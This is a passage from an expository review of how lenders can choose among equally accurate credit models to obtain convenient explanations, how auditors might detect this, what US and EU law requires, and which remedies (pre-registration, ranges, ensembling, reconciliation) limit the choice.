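*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* tests detection on a related problem, where a company has several counterfactual explanations of a decision and chooses which to show. In its opening example, a rejected applicant learns that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have got it if she had identified as male. The lender's employee had said he preferred explanations that change the fewest features, so by his own standard he should have given her the second one. In the study, an explanation is cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher under the criterion that is supposed to determine the choice.

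The study considers auditors who can see the full procedure, part of it, or only the explanations. Its experiments used census data on income, a random forest, and DiCE, software that changes a person's features at random until the prediction flips. The dishonest provider avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

An auditor with full access has the model, the method, the random seeds and the stated criterion. When the criterion was closeness to the person's actual details, the auditor could see that the provider hadn't always returned the closest explanation. When the criterion was the number of features changed, there were no discrepancies among the first ten people and eight among the first 100. The study gives no overall detection rate, but a larger audit is much more likely to find a discrepancy. If 8% of cases reveal one, an audit of ten random people will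 find none about 43% of the time, and an audit of 50 will find none less than 2% of the time.

An auditor with partial access may not know which random seeds the provider used. In a comparison of 100 pairs of runs, each run was averaged over 500 people. One run in each pair could change any feature, and the other had to leave the sensitive ones unchanged. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so the run that hid something looked better. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first explanation that works, and a smaller search may by chance lead it to a simpler one. An auditor therefore can't rely on quality scores to identify the dishonest provider.

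According to the study, detecting the choice from the explanations alone is infeasible in almost all realistic cases. One exception is when the explanations contradict what the company says about its model. For example, if the company says it uses a simple linear model, rejected applicants could disprove this by comparing their explanations and finding that a higher income would have helped the women but hurt the men. But this exposes a false description of the model, and a company can choose a model for its explanations without describing it falsely.

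Even an auditor with full access can miss the choice, because the provider can choose its criterion after seeing the explanations. In another of the study's examples, an explanation that changes gender is best by the number of features changed, while one that leaves gender alone is best by closeness, and both criteria are respectable. A lender choosing among models can choose its performance measure in the same way. In Woźnica and colleagues' comparison, AutoGluon's best model had higher accuracy than H2O's on 24 of the 28 datasets, but H2O's had higher recall (the share of actual positives it finds) on 25.

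According to the study, an auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one better explanation, but to clear the provider, the auditor would have to check every explanation the procedure could have produced.

### Does the explanation fit the model?

Another kind of test checks whether an explanation correctly describes the model. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose one called AXE, which scores an explanation by how well the features it names predict the model's own decisions. For each applicant, AXE

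1. takes the few features that the explanation ranks highest;
2. finds the applicants who are most similar on those features alone;
3. predicts the model's decision for this applicant from its decisions for the similar ones.

The score is the share of applicants for whom this prediction is right. The simplest example has two unrelated features and a model that uses only one of them. An explanation scores about 100% if it names the feature the model uses and about 50%, no better than chance, if it names the other.

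AXE uses only real cases, which protects it from a known way of fooling SHAP and similar software. An attacker can build a model that bases its decisions on race for real people but on an irrelevant feature for the artificial cases that SHAP creates, so SHAP ranks the irrelevant feature as the most important.

Rawal and colleagues recreated this attack on data about German credit, reoffending (COMPAS) and crime rates, producing ten edited models. For all ten, explanations that named the protected feature scored higher on AXE (0.96 to 1.00) than those that named an irrelevant one (0.68 to 0.77). AXE's reported 100% detection rate comes from these ten cases. Two older metrics, which alter the inputs and measure how the output changes, failed in three and seven of the ten cases, or half the time overall. Ten cases from three datasets are a small sample. A test that worked 75% of the time would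 still succeed in all ten about 6% of the time.

All ten models had been edited to deceive. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, describe the same experiment as detecting misleading models from a Rashomon set, and the edited models do make similar predictions to the original. But none was an ordinary model that somebody had selected, so the 100% figure doesn't measure how often AXE would detect selection.

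AXE should in fact approve of a selected model's explanation. One of its principles is that when two models make similar predictions in different ways, their explanations should differ too. The lender's linear example shows what follows. Take the income-only and postcode-heavy models, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two features, and suppose the lender approves everyone whose predicted repayment is above average. If the features are normally distributed and there are plenty of cases, AXE would give roughly these scores:

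| Model | Explanation names income | Explanation names postcode |
|---|---|---|
| income-only | 100% | 90% |
| postcode-heavy | 90% | 100% |

The truthful explanation gets a nearly perfect AXE score for either model, so a lender that picked the income-only model to avoid discussing postcodes would pass. AXE could catch a lender that deployed the postcode-heavy model and claimed that income was the main reason, but the auditor would have to score both explanations, because the false one's 90% looks respectable on its own. As tests like this make false explanations riskier, choosing a different model becomes a safer way for a developer to get the explanation it wants.

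### Measuring how unusual an explanation is

An auditor who can't prove that the lender chose its model for its explanation can still measure how unusual that explanation is among good models. For the lender whose model attributes 3% to postcode, the auditor might find that 2% of 200 comparable models attribute as little, or 20% if only linear models are counted. The auditor should report both numbers, because how unusual the explanation looks depends on which models it is compared with.

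The auditor should decide which models belong in the comparison before looking at the lender's figure. Otherwise, an auditor who suspects the lender could keep adjusting the comparison until the figure looked extreme, which is the same fault the audit is meant to find. Zhang and Chu similarly recommend that fairness auditors declare the acceptable computing settings and the tests in advance, then report how far each verdict varies across those settings, separately from sampling uncertainty.

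SHAP can give different results each time it runs, so *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* recommends repeating the whole process several times, reporting the spread of results instead of a single run, and comparing that spread with what chance alone would produce. If repeated runs on the lender's own model put postcode between 2% and 9%, the reported 3% may come from a lucky run rather than an unusual model.

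The auditor can also show the lender a model that is just as accurate on new cases but ranks postcode first. One such model is enough to show that the lender could have had a different explanation without losing accuracy, so they don't need to argue about which models are typical. The lender may have a good reason to prefer its own model, such as that customers can follow it more easily, and the auditor can ask for evidence of that. The auditor doesn't need to know what the lender intended, so this works just as well when an analyst stopped at the second model because its explanation looked right.

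## Does any law reach the choice among equally good models?

An auditor with the lender's data can build an equally accurate model that yields a different reason for a refusal. A refused applicant has only what the law requires the lender to tell them, which in the United States and the European Union is generally an explanation of the model the lender used. Models that the lender trained and discarded matter legally in only a few situations, and the main one in US lending narrowed sharply in July 2026.

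### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains in its official *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of their car.

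A lender can therefore tell the applicant that the main reason was income if it deploys the income model, but not if it deploys the postcode model. The comments don't require the lender to explain how it chose its model or to mention any others.

The notice can also be very short. The CFPB does not require a specific number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's residence was too short.

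Lenders also have some choice over how to pick the reasons from a given model. The CFPB accepts two methods, and any other that gives substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and report the largest shortfalls. One uses the average among applicants who passed or only just passed the minimum score, restricted to those at or slightly above it, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Here is an invented example:

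| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, applicants who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 26 | 40 |
| Postcode | 15 | 25 | 27 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls short by 6 points on income and 10 on postcode, so postcode ranks first. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 20 points on income and 12 on postcode, so income ranks first. In a model with 20 factors, the choice of comparison group could decide which four appear in the notice, so a lender may be able to change its stated reasons without changing its model.

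A circular from the CFPB (2023) addressed lenders that picked reasons from the checklist in its sample forms, even when those reasons didn't accurately describe an AI model's decision. In May 2025 the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* includes a 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms among them. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists several withdrawn items about AI-based refusals, so the 2023 circular was probably withdrawn too. But the duty to give accurate reasons doesn't depend on the circulars, and the CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B didn't change it.

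### The effects test and its removal

A discarded model matters most under the doctrine of disparate impact, which makes some practices unlawful because they put a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. Usually, the applicant first shows that a practice harms the group disproportionately. The lender then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need.

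Suppose the postcode model approves far fewer Black applicants than white ones. The lender could defend it by showing that it predicts defaults well. If the income model predicts them equally well and has a smaller racial gap in approvals, that defence is much weaker.

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the test's removal. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test and added a statement that the Act doesn't provide for it. It also deleted a comment warning that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could fail the test. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

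A lender still can't use a neutral-looking factor as a proxy for a protected characteristic if it designed or applied that factor intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. If a lender trained 300 models and deliberately kept the one that refused the most Black applicants, its records of the other 299 could be important evidence. But an applicant would have to prove the intention, and a lender that picked a model to avoid awkward questions about postcodes may not have meant to disadvantage anyone.

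The legal dispute is mostly about the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws with phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect". ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, which the CFPB reads as covering only intentional discrimination. Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. They can also cite a 1976 Senate report on ECOA, which said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB accepts that this history supports the old test but gives the text more weight.

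The text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is less decisive than the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) suggests. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no language about effects. The CFPB distinguishes that section because a closely connected one does have such language, while no part of ECOA does. The distinction is reasonable, but a court could easily reject it.

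Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. Two nonprofit groups and two companies filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. One of the companies, SolasAI, sells software for finding and reducing bias in credit models (Mondaq, *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*), so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The last brief is due by 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Lenders must follow the new rule unless a court sets it aside.

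The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims for many home loans. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the change will probably matter most for credit cards, car finance, personal loans and some business loans. State laws can still apply to these types of credit. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, but in September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down.

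### Is there a duty to search for less discriminatory models?

Disparate-impact law lets an applicant defeat the lender's defence by pointing to a better model, but the applicant rarely has the data to find one. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that this burden should fall on the lender. A lender defending its model would have to show that it made a reasonable search before deploying it. The paper argues from model multiplicity that if equally accurate models with smaller gaps usually exist, and a reasonable search would find one, a lender can't call its model's larger gap necessary. It also proposes writing the duty to search into new rules on algorithms, so that it applies without a lawsuit.

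This would be a major change because it would make the lender's search for models part of its legal defence. The lender would need to document the models it considered, and a court could ask why it rejected a fairer one.

One objection is that searching in this way requires lenders to take race into account. The CFPB worries that liability for disparate impact leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies, which ECOA was meant to prevent. The mortgage lenders suing New Jersey similarly argue that the state's disparate-impact rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

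The disagreement is about what counts as considering race. A lender can train 100 models without using race as an input, measure the racial gap in approvals for each, and deploy the model with the smallest gap. That model doesn't use race to assess an applicant, but race influenced the lender's choice of model. Supporters of the duty can compare this with testing any other policy for unintended harm. Critics can reply that the lender picked the model for its racial results. The CFPB's new comment on proxies makes this harder for lenders because it covers intent to advantage people as well as to disadvantage them. A lender that chose particular factors because they raised approvals for one group might worry about breaking the rule.

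The CFPB also fears that uncertainty about liability will discourage lenders from trying new or cheaper methods. Another objection is the cost of training many models. Retraining a small credit model 60 times is easy, but in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical to train enough models to capture multiplicity at the size used by HireVue, a recruitment company that assesses candidates' written answers and video interviews. A duty limited to a reasonable search could allow for this, but courts would have to decide how much searching is reasonable.

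The duty is still a proposal about how courts and regulators should apply discrimination law. Its legal basis is strongest where the law clearly allows disparate-impact claims, as in housing. For most other consumer credit, the CFPB's new rule leaves the duty without support in federal regulation.

Even if courts adopted the duty, it would cover gaps between groups, not explanations. If the income and postcode models had the same gap in approvals, neither would be the less discriminatory alternative, so the lender could deploy whichever gave the more convenient reason and never mention the other.

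Ganesh and colleagues argue that Canadian anti-discrimination law could apply to hiring when the choice among equally good models makes decisions more arbitrary for a protected group. If good models gave conflicting decisions for 40% of the women who applied and only 10% of the men, women would face more arbitrary decisions even if each model hired equal shares of both. This argument wouldn't help someone whose group faced no more arbitrariness than others, and Ganesh and colleagues say there are few legal arguments against arbitrariness as such.

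### Explanations under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions that significantly affect them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged that her finances weren't good enough.

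The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula isn't enough on its own. The Court suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling someone the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

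This goes further than a US refusal notice, because an applicant might learn that a typical income would have got them the loan. But the explanation still concerns the procedure that produced the decision, so the ruling gives the applicant no obvious right to hear about discarded models, which played no part in it. Regulators have more power, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them demand the information they need for their work. That could include records of a model search, if the lender kept any.

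The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. A new EU directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, partly fills this gap. When a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review. The reviewer could consider whether another approach would have been fairer, but the lender doesn't have to show the borrower its other models.

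The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the provider must prepare technical documentation that explains its main design choices and the reasons for them, what it designed the system to optimise, and any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. The documentation must also include test records.

This is as close as the main European rules come to requiring a developer to explain why it chose its model. The lender's team chose its income model because it preferred the model's explanation, but the lender could truthfully write only that it chose an accurate model whose decisions were easy to justify. Annex IV doesn't expressly require the developer to list every model it trained, and the documentation goes to the authorities, not to borrowers.

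These requirements don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and similar uses (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 86 of the AI Act gives the affected person a separate right to an explanation. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation using it for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so in many credit cases the GDPR may apply instead.

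It is unclear whether borrowers can use Article 86 before December 2027. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. A lender could argue that the right applies to no system until those rules apply. Either way, the explanation would be about the system that contributed to the decision.

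### Bank supervision, hiring audits and the courts

Chou and colleagues reviewed rules on high-stakes models in ten settings, including credit, insurance, hiring, policing and criminal justice, and scientific publishing. They started with existing lists of rules and used a language model to search for more, then reviewed the results by hand. They report 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings.

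The published list appears to reach 54 by counting three laws (the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, the GDPR and a UK data law) once in each of five settings, which leaves about 42 different texts. Most are from the US or Europe, and a search that began with a language model could easily have missed some, so the list is better evidence about common legal approaches than about laws worldwide.

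All ten settings require some documentation. In most, a regulator or court may be able to test the model, and many sometimes allow access to code or training data. None requires a developer to register its model search in advance. In practice, only some researchers do this, voluntarily, for a study.

These findings describe the settings as a whole, and individual texts can offer much less. For SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's guidance on how banks manage the risks of their models, Chou and colleagues list only the organisation's own review. A bank's reviewers might ask to see the rejected models, but the guidance gives borrowers no access to them. EU rules on the models banks use to set their capital can give supervisors the code and data needed to rerun the training, but this reproduces only the model the bank kept.

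New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The audit reports impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require employers to compare their tools with equally accurate alternatives. It also doesn't cover loans.

Courts have sometimes ordered much more disclosure, though none of the 11 rulings that Chou and colleagues list concerned credit. Five of them gave access to source code, one allowed testing, and five gave access only to documentation. All five source-code rulings concerned software that analyses DNA evidence in criminal cases, where a defendant's liberty is at stake.

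An Idaho law on tools that courts use for bail decisions may go furthest. Chou and colleagues list it as guaranteeing access to the model and its training data. The statute also makes public the records that a tool's builder used to build or validate it. One could argue that these include records of other models the builder tried, but a builder that kept none would have nothing to disclose.

### What one refused borrower could find out

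Suppose the lender uses its income model to refuse an applicant a personal loan, and the postcode model it discarded would have refused them too. The table shows what the applicant could get under each rule if that rule applied.

| Rule | What the borrower can get | Would it reveal the postcode model? |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA refusal notice (US) | The main reasons for the refusal | No |
| GDPR (EU) | An explanation of how the lender used their data | No |
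| Consumer credit directive (EU) | An explanation and a human review | Not as of right |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, possibly only from December 2027 | No |
| AI Act technical documentation (EU) | Nothing directly, since it goes to authorities from December 2027 | Only if an authority obtains and shares it |
| SR 26-2 (US banks) | Nothing | No |
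| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Nothing, since it covers hiring | No |

The borrower could therefore receive a full and accurate explanation under any of these rules without ever learning that the postcode model existed. Asking the lender directly might work, but none of the rules clearly requires the lender to answer.

A lawsuit offers a better chance. US courts can order the parties to disclose relevant documents, and Chou and colleagues note that under the rules on expert evidence, the other side sometimes gets enough code and data to rerun the training. The borrower's expert could then train other models and might find one that ranks postcode first. But the borrower first needs a legal claim, and an accurate explanation from a conveniently chosen model doesn't obviously provide one.

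If the loan were a mortgage, the borrower might have a claim under the Fair Housing Act. They would first have to show that the income model disproportionately harms a protected group. The postcode model would then help the borrower only if it met the lender's needs with a smaller disparity. If its disparity were larger, which is quite possible when postcodes act as a proxy for race, the lender could cite the postcode model to defend the income model.

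## Which remedies limit the choice, and what do they cost?

Borrowers rarely have a legal way to see the models that a lender discarded, so limiting the choice depends mostly on rules that developers, courts and regulators adopt. Some remedies restrict when or how a developer can choose a model. Others make the choice matter less by showing the alternatives or combining several models.

### Registering the search and keeping old versions

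Chou and colleagues think registering a search plan is straightforward and takes little work for one-off analyses, such as DNA evidence or an expert's estimate in a lawsuit, because the expert only has to plan one search. Drug trials in the United States already use this kind of registration.

Estimates of how much climate change contributed to extreme wildfire growth ranged from −0.11 to 0.48 among good models. An oil company's expert who had committed to using the standard search and choosing the model with the lowest Brier score would have had to report 0.32.

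Sharma and colleagues add that a plan must cover all the models and settings that automated software might try. If the plan specifies only "boosted trees, tuned in the usual way", the expert can still choose among hundreds of models.

Searching privately before registering a plan is a particular problem with public data, because anyone could have analysed the data already. A court could ask both sides to agree on a plan, or have a neutral expert write it.

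The main drawback is inflexibility. If the expert finds an unforeseen error in the data, they have to depart from the plan, and each departure gives them another chance to choose a model for its explanation.

Pre-registration is a poor fit for a model that a lender uses every day, because the lender may retrain it every few months, add new data, or switch from predicting default within one year to predicting it within two. Chou and colleagues suggest that developers instead keep dated versions of such models, so that reviewers can check a disputed decision against the version that produced it.

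Suppose version 12 of a lender's model refuses an applicant in March, and the applicant complains in June, when the lender is using version 14. If the lender hasn't kept version 12, it could train new models until it found a good one that also refused the applicant, then present that model as confirmation of the refusal. Requiring the lender to produce version 12 prevents it from substituting a new model for the one that made the decision. The lender should also keep the applicant's data, the code that prepared it and the computing settings, since different hardware can change a few decisions.

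Keeping versions leaves a record, though it does not limit how the lender chose version 12. If postcode was a main reason under version 11 but no longer a reason under version 12, while 99% of decisions stayed the same, an auditor could ask why the lender switched.

### Reporting a range instead of one value

A lender could also choose freely but report how much the explanation varies among good models. Here is what it might publish for the income-only model in the earlier linear example, where income and postcode have a correlation of 0.95. The reported range covers every linear model within 1% of the best loss.

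| Reliance on | Lender's model | Lowest among good models | Highest among good models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Income | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Both together | 1.68 | 1.58 | 1.81 |

The report shows that the lender's model doesn't rely on postcode but other good models rely on it heavily, and that every good model relies on at least one of the two features. Someone who saw only the figures for the lender's model would learn neither fact about the other good models.

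The result depends on who sets the tolerance. Suppose the lender had deployed the balanced model, whose reliance on postcode is 1.18. With a tolerance of 0.1% instead of 1%, it could report a range of 1.08 to 1.32, which would suggest that every good model relies on postcode. The lender could also narrow the range by leaving out some types of model, or by reporting only the models that ordinary retraining produced. It would be better for a regulator to set the same model class and tolerance for all similar lenders.

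An exact range is practical only for models that are easy to search, such as linear models. It also gives a single very unusual model as much influence as hundreds of ordinary models, so an explanation histogram is more informative when the lender can produce one.

Ranges are more useful to regulators and researchers than to applicants. Someone refused by the income-only model needs to know that their income was the reason. Learning that another model might have refused them because of their postcode won't help them get a loan from this lender.

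### Explaining only what good models agree on

*Partial Order in Chaos* proposes that an explanation report only what every good model agrees on. If the models disagree about whether a feature raised or lowered a prediction, the explanation leaves that feature out. If they agree on the direction of two features' effects but not on which mattered more, it includes both without ranking one above the other. The result is a partial order, which ranks only some pairs of features.

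The paper illustrates this with five neural networks trained on artificial data. For one case, four of them ranked feature 2 above feature 1, and the fifth, which was the second most accurate, ranked feature 1 higher. Averaging the explanations puts feature 2 first, even though the process that generated the data treats the two features identically. The partial order doesn't rank the two against each other, but places both above feature 3, as all five networks did.

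The method also gave useful explanations on real data. One test compared two defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS investigation. A 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences had a risk score of 6, and a 54-year-old white man with three had a score of 3. In the best-fitting model of the scores, race explained part of the difference. But among models within 2% of the lowest loss, race could also push the other way, so the explanation left it out. Every good model agreed that age was the main reason. (Again, this describes models of the scores, not COMPAS itself.)

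The drawback is that people learn less. On census data about income, with a tolerance of about three percentage points of extra error, the method kept 54% of the statements it could have made about a single model. With 12 features, there are 12 statements about direction and 66 comparisons for each person, so the method withheld about 36 of the 78 on average.

Redundant features make the problem worse. In the lender's example with a correlation of 0.95, good models differ on the direction of both features' effects, so a refused applicant would get no reasons at all. At a correlation of 0.9, an applicant who was below average on both features could be told that both counted against them, but not which mattered more. The method therefore gives the least information when the developer has the most choice. It also can't replace a US refusal notice, which must give the main reasons from the model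 that the lender used.

A lender could even use this method to hide a feature. If postcode counted against an applicant in nearly all good models, the lender could raise the tolerance or add another type of model until the set included one where it didn't. The explanation would then leave out postcode.

Requiring less than complete agreement would make this harder, but the rankings could then contradict themselves. Suppose three models rank the features as follows:

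- Model A: income, postcode, age
- Model B: postcode, age, income
- Model C: age, income, postcode

Two of the three models put income above postcode, two put postcode above age, and two put age above income, so a majority vote gives no consistent ranking. If at least 90% of models had to agree on each comparison, a cycle like this would need at least ten features. A 90% rule might therefore be a reasonable compromise for short explanations.

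Agreement also means little if the models are too similar. In the census experiment, gender hardly affected the prediction for one woman in any of the random forests considered. The paper suggests that a company she sued could argue that none of its models relied on gender. But every forest used at least 798 trees from the same set of 1,000, so any two shared at least 596. Their agreement is weak evidence about other types of model the company might have used.

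### Averaging many models

A lender can reduce the influence of chance on its explanations by deploying the average of several models. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, tested this on five financial datasets. They trained 1,000 neural networks on each, changing only the random starting weights. They then measured how often two networks, or two averages of four networks, gave a person the same top five features with the same signs. These are the results for an approximate form of SHAP:

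| Dataset | Number of features | Single networks | Averages of four | Averages of four with extra variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 | 18% | 39% | 55% |
| German credit | 70 | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Adult (census income) | 6 | 63% | 75% | 81% |
| Default Credit | 90 | 29% | 54% | 58% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 39% | 60% | 62% |

The researchers created the extra variants by adding small random changes to the trained networks' weights and by taking models from low-loss paths between pairs of networks. The variants make the average more stable without training as many networks separately. With a different explanation method, two trained networks and their variants matched the consistency of 12 ordinary networks on HELOC.

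Averages of four networks still often gave different explanations. The high scores on the census data mean less than they seem to, because the explanation could include five of the only six features. Larger averages gave more consistent explanations. On Give Me Some Credit, the typical chance of getting the same top five features rose from 50% with single networks to 95% with averages of up to 20, again using the other explanation method.

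Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, let several models vote and withhold the decision when the majority is too small to be statistically significant. With ten models and a 5% significance level, at least nine have to agree. On seven datasets, different ensembles of ten models never gave the same person opposite decisions, and in most cases they withheld between 1% and 5% of decisions. At those rates, a lender with 10,000 applicants would need another way to decide on 100 to 500 of them.

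Black and colleagues also prove that two models can make identical decisions but respond completely differently, almost everywhere, to small changes in the features. But in practice, averaging roughly doubled the agreement between explanations on the main measures.

But the lender still chooses which models to average. In the linear example, the average of the income-only and postcode-heavy models is exactly the balanced model, which has a postcode reliance of 1.18. If the lender averages nine copies of the income-only model with one postcode-heavy model, the reliance falls to 1.01. The lender could truthfully say it had averaged ten good models, although most people would expect those models to be more varied.

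Ley and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one group of settings per dataset. Brunet and colleagues found far more contradictory reasons when they varied model families and settings than when they varied only the seed. Averaging over seeds therefore removes one of the less effective ways for a lender to get the explanation it wants. To limit the other ways, the lender would have to commit in advance to including only certain kinds of model.

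Averaging usually maintains or improves accuracy, but the lender has to run more models, and nobody can follow 20 neural networks the way they could follow a small decision tree. The lender also has to make its decisions with the average, because an explanation of the average would be false if a single model made the decisions.

### Reconciling two models that disagree

Instead of averaging two models, a lender and its critic could use data to find out where each is wrong. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, propose an algorithm called Reconcile that does this:

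1. Find the people whose predictions differ by more than a chosen amount, $\epsilon$. Stop if they make up less than a chosen share of the population, $\alpha$.
2. Put the people who get a higher prediction from the first model in one group, and those who get a higher prediction from the second in another.
3. Compare each model's average prediction for each group with what happened to that group. Find the largest error, giving more weight to larger groups.
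4. Correct that model by shifting all its predictions for that group by the size of the error, then start again.

(Here $\epsilon$ is a difference between predictions, not the tolerance that defines a Rashomon set.)

Suppose the lender's two models disagree about a group that makes up 10% of applicants. The income model predicts that 35% of them will default, the postcode model predicts 15%, and 18% actually do. If this is the largest error, Reconcile lowers the income model's predictions for the group by 17 percentage points. For a group with share $\mu$ and an average error of $\Delta$, this lowers the Brier score by

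$$\mu\Delta^2 = 0.1 \times 0.17^2 \approx 0.003.$$

Each correction makes one of the models more accurate by lowering its Brier score, which can't go below zero, so the process has to end. Roth and colleagues conclude that two people who accept the same data can't justify keeping models that disagree about many predictions.

The models may still agree on the wrong answer. Roth and colleagues describe one world where it rains with 50% probability every day and another where someone chose the rainy days at random before time began. We can't tell the two apart from a record of past rain. The models may also still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a panel of experts or using the more favourable prediction, which a lender could afford because there would be so few.

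Reconcile needs fresh data that neither model was trained on. The number of cases required for its theoretical guarantee grows roughly with $1/(\alpha^3\epsilon^2)$. If the models may differ by more than 10 percentage points for at most about 5% of people, this comes to 800,000 cases, not counting some further factors that the formula leaves out. Less data can be enough in practice. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) tested the algorithm on five common datasets and found that it quickly made pairs of models almost identical in their predictions. They also developed a version that combines many models in sequence.

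Chou and colleagues tested what happens when someone chooses the rival model strategically. They chose an honest reference model using half the validation data, so that Reconcile wouldn't automatically favour it. For each person, they picked the good model that most confidently reversed the reference model's decision, and ran Reconcile on the pair. The rival prevailed if both corrected models made the reversed decision. They compared this result with the average for a rival drawn at random from the good models.

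| Dataset | Chosen rival prevailed | Random rival prevailed | Ratio | Still disputed, chosen rival | Still disputed, random rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 6.5% | 1.07% | 6.1 | 18.8% | 8.5% |
| COMPAS | 30.99% | 7.52% | 4.1 | 15.0% | 6.9% |
| Adult | 8.55% | 1.27% | 6.7 | 71.1% | 16.2% |
| German credit | 41.85% | 19.88% | 2.1 | 7.7% | 3.8% |

Reconcile resolved most disputes on the HELOC, COMPAS and German data, and it kept the original decision more often than it reversed it. On the census data, most disputes with a chosen rival remained unresolved. These results seem to cover only people whose decision at least one good model reverses. With chosen rivals, about 80% of the census cases ended up reversed or still disputed, but good models in the earlier experiment could reverse fewer than 5% of all decisions in that dataset.

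The ratios overstate how much more often a chosen rival wins a dispute, because many random rivals already agreed with the reference model. If one good model in five reverses a typical person's decision, and rivals that already agree never change it, then the random rivals that disagreed would have won about 5% of the time on HELOC, close to the 6.5% for chosen rivals. Much of the advantage may therefore come from finding a model that disagrees. But a lender who wants support in a dispute would look for such a model, so Reconcile works better if the lender can't choose the rival.

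Reconcile also does little to stop a developer from choosing a model for its explanation, because it makes the models' predictions agree but not their reasons. The corrections can also make a model harder to explain. For example, after Reconcile corrects the income model, that model's predictions also depend on postcode, because the postcode model helps determine which applicants get the correction.

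Roth and colleagues also suggest a way for outsiders to challenge a model without building a complete rival. Anyone could name a group for which they think the model's predictions are wrong on average. The developer would check the claim against data set aside for the purpose, and correct the model if the group and the error were both large enough. These challenges could expose inaccurate predictions, but they would not stop a lender from choosing a model for its explanation if the model's predictions were accurate.

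### Fixing the rule or drawing at random

A lender could instead give up its freedom to choose among the good models. The simplest rule is to deploy the model with the lowest validation loss. An auditor can check that the lender followed the rule, and the lender can't reject that model because of its explanation. But when hundreds of models are nearly tied, which one has the lowest loss depends largely on which cases happened to be in the validation data. The rule would also stop the lender from choosing a fairer or simpler model that was almost as accurate.

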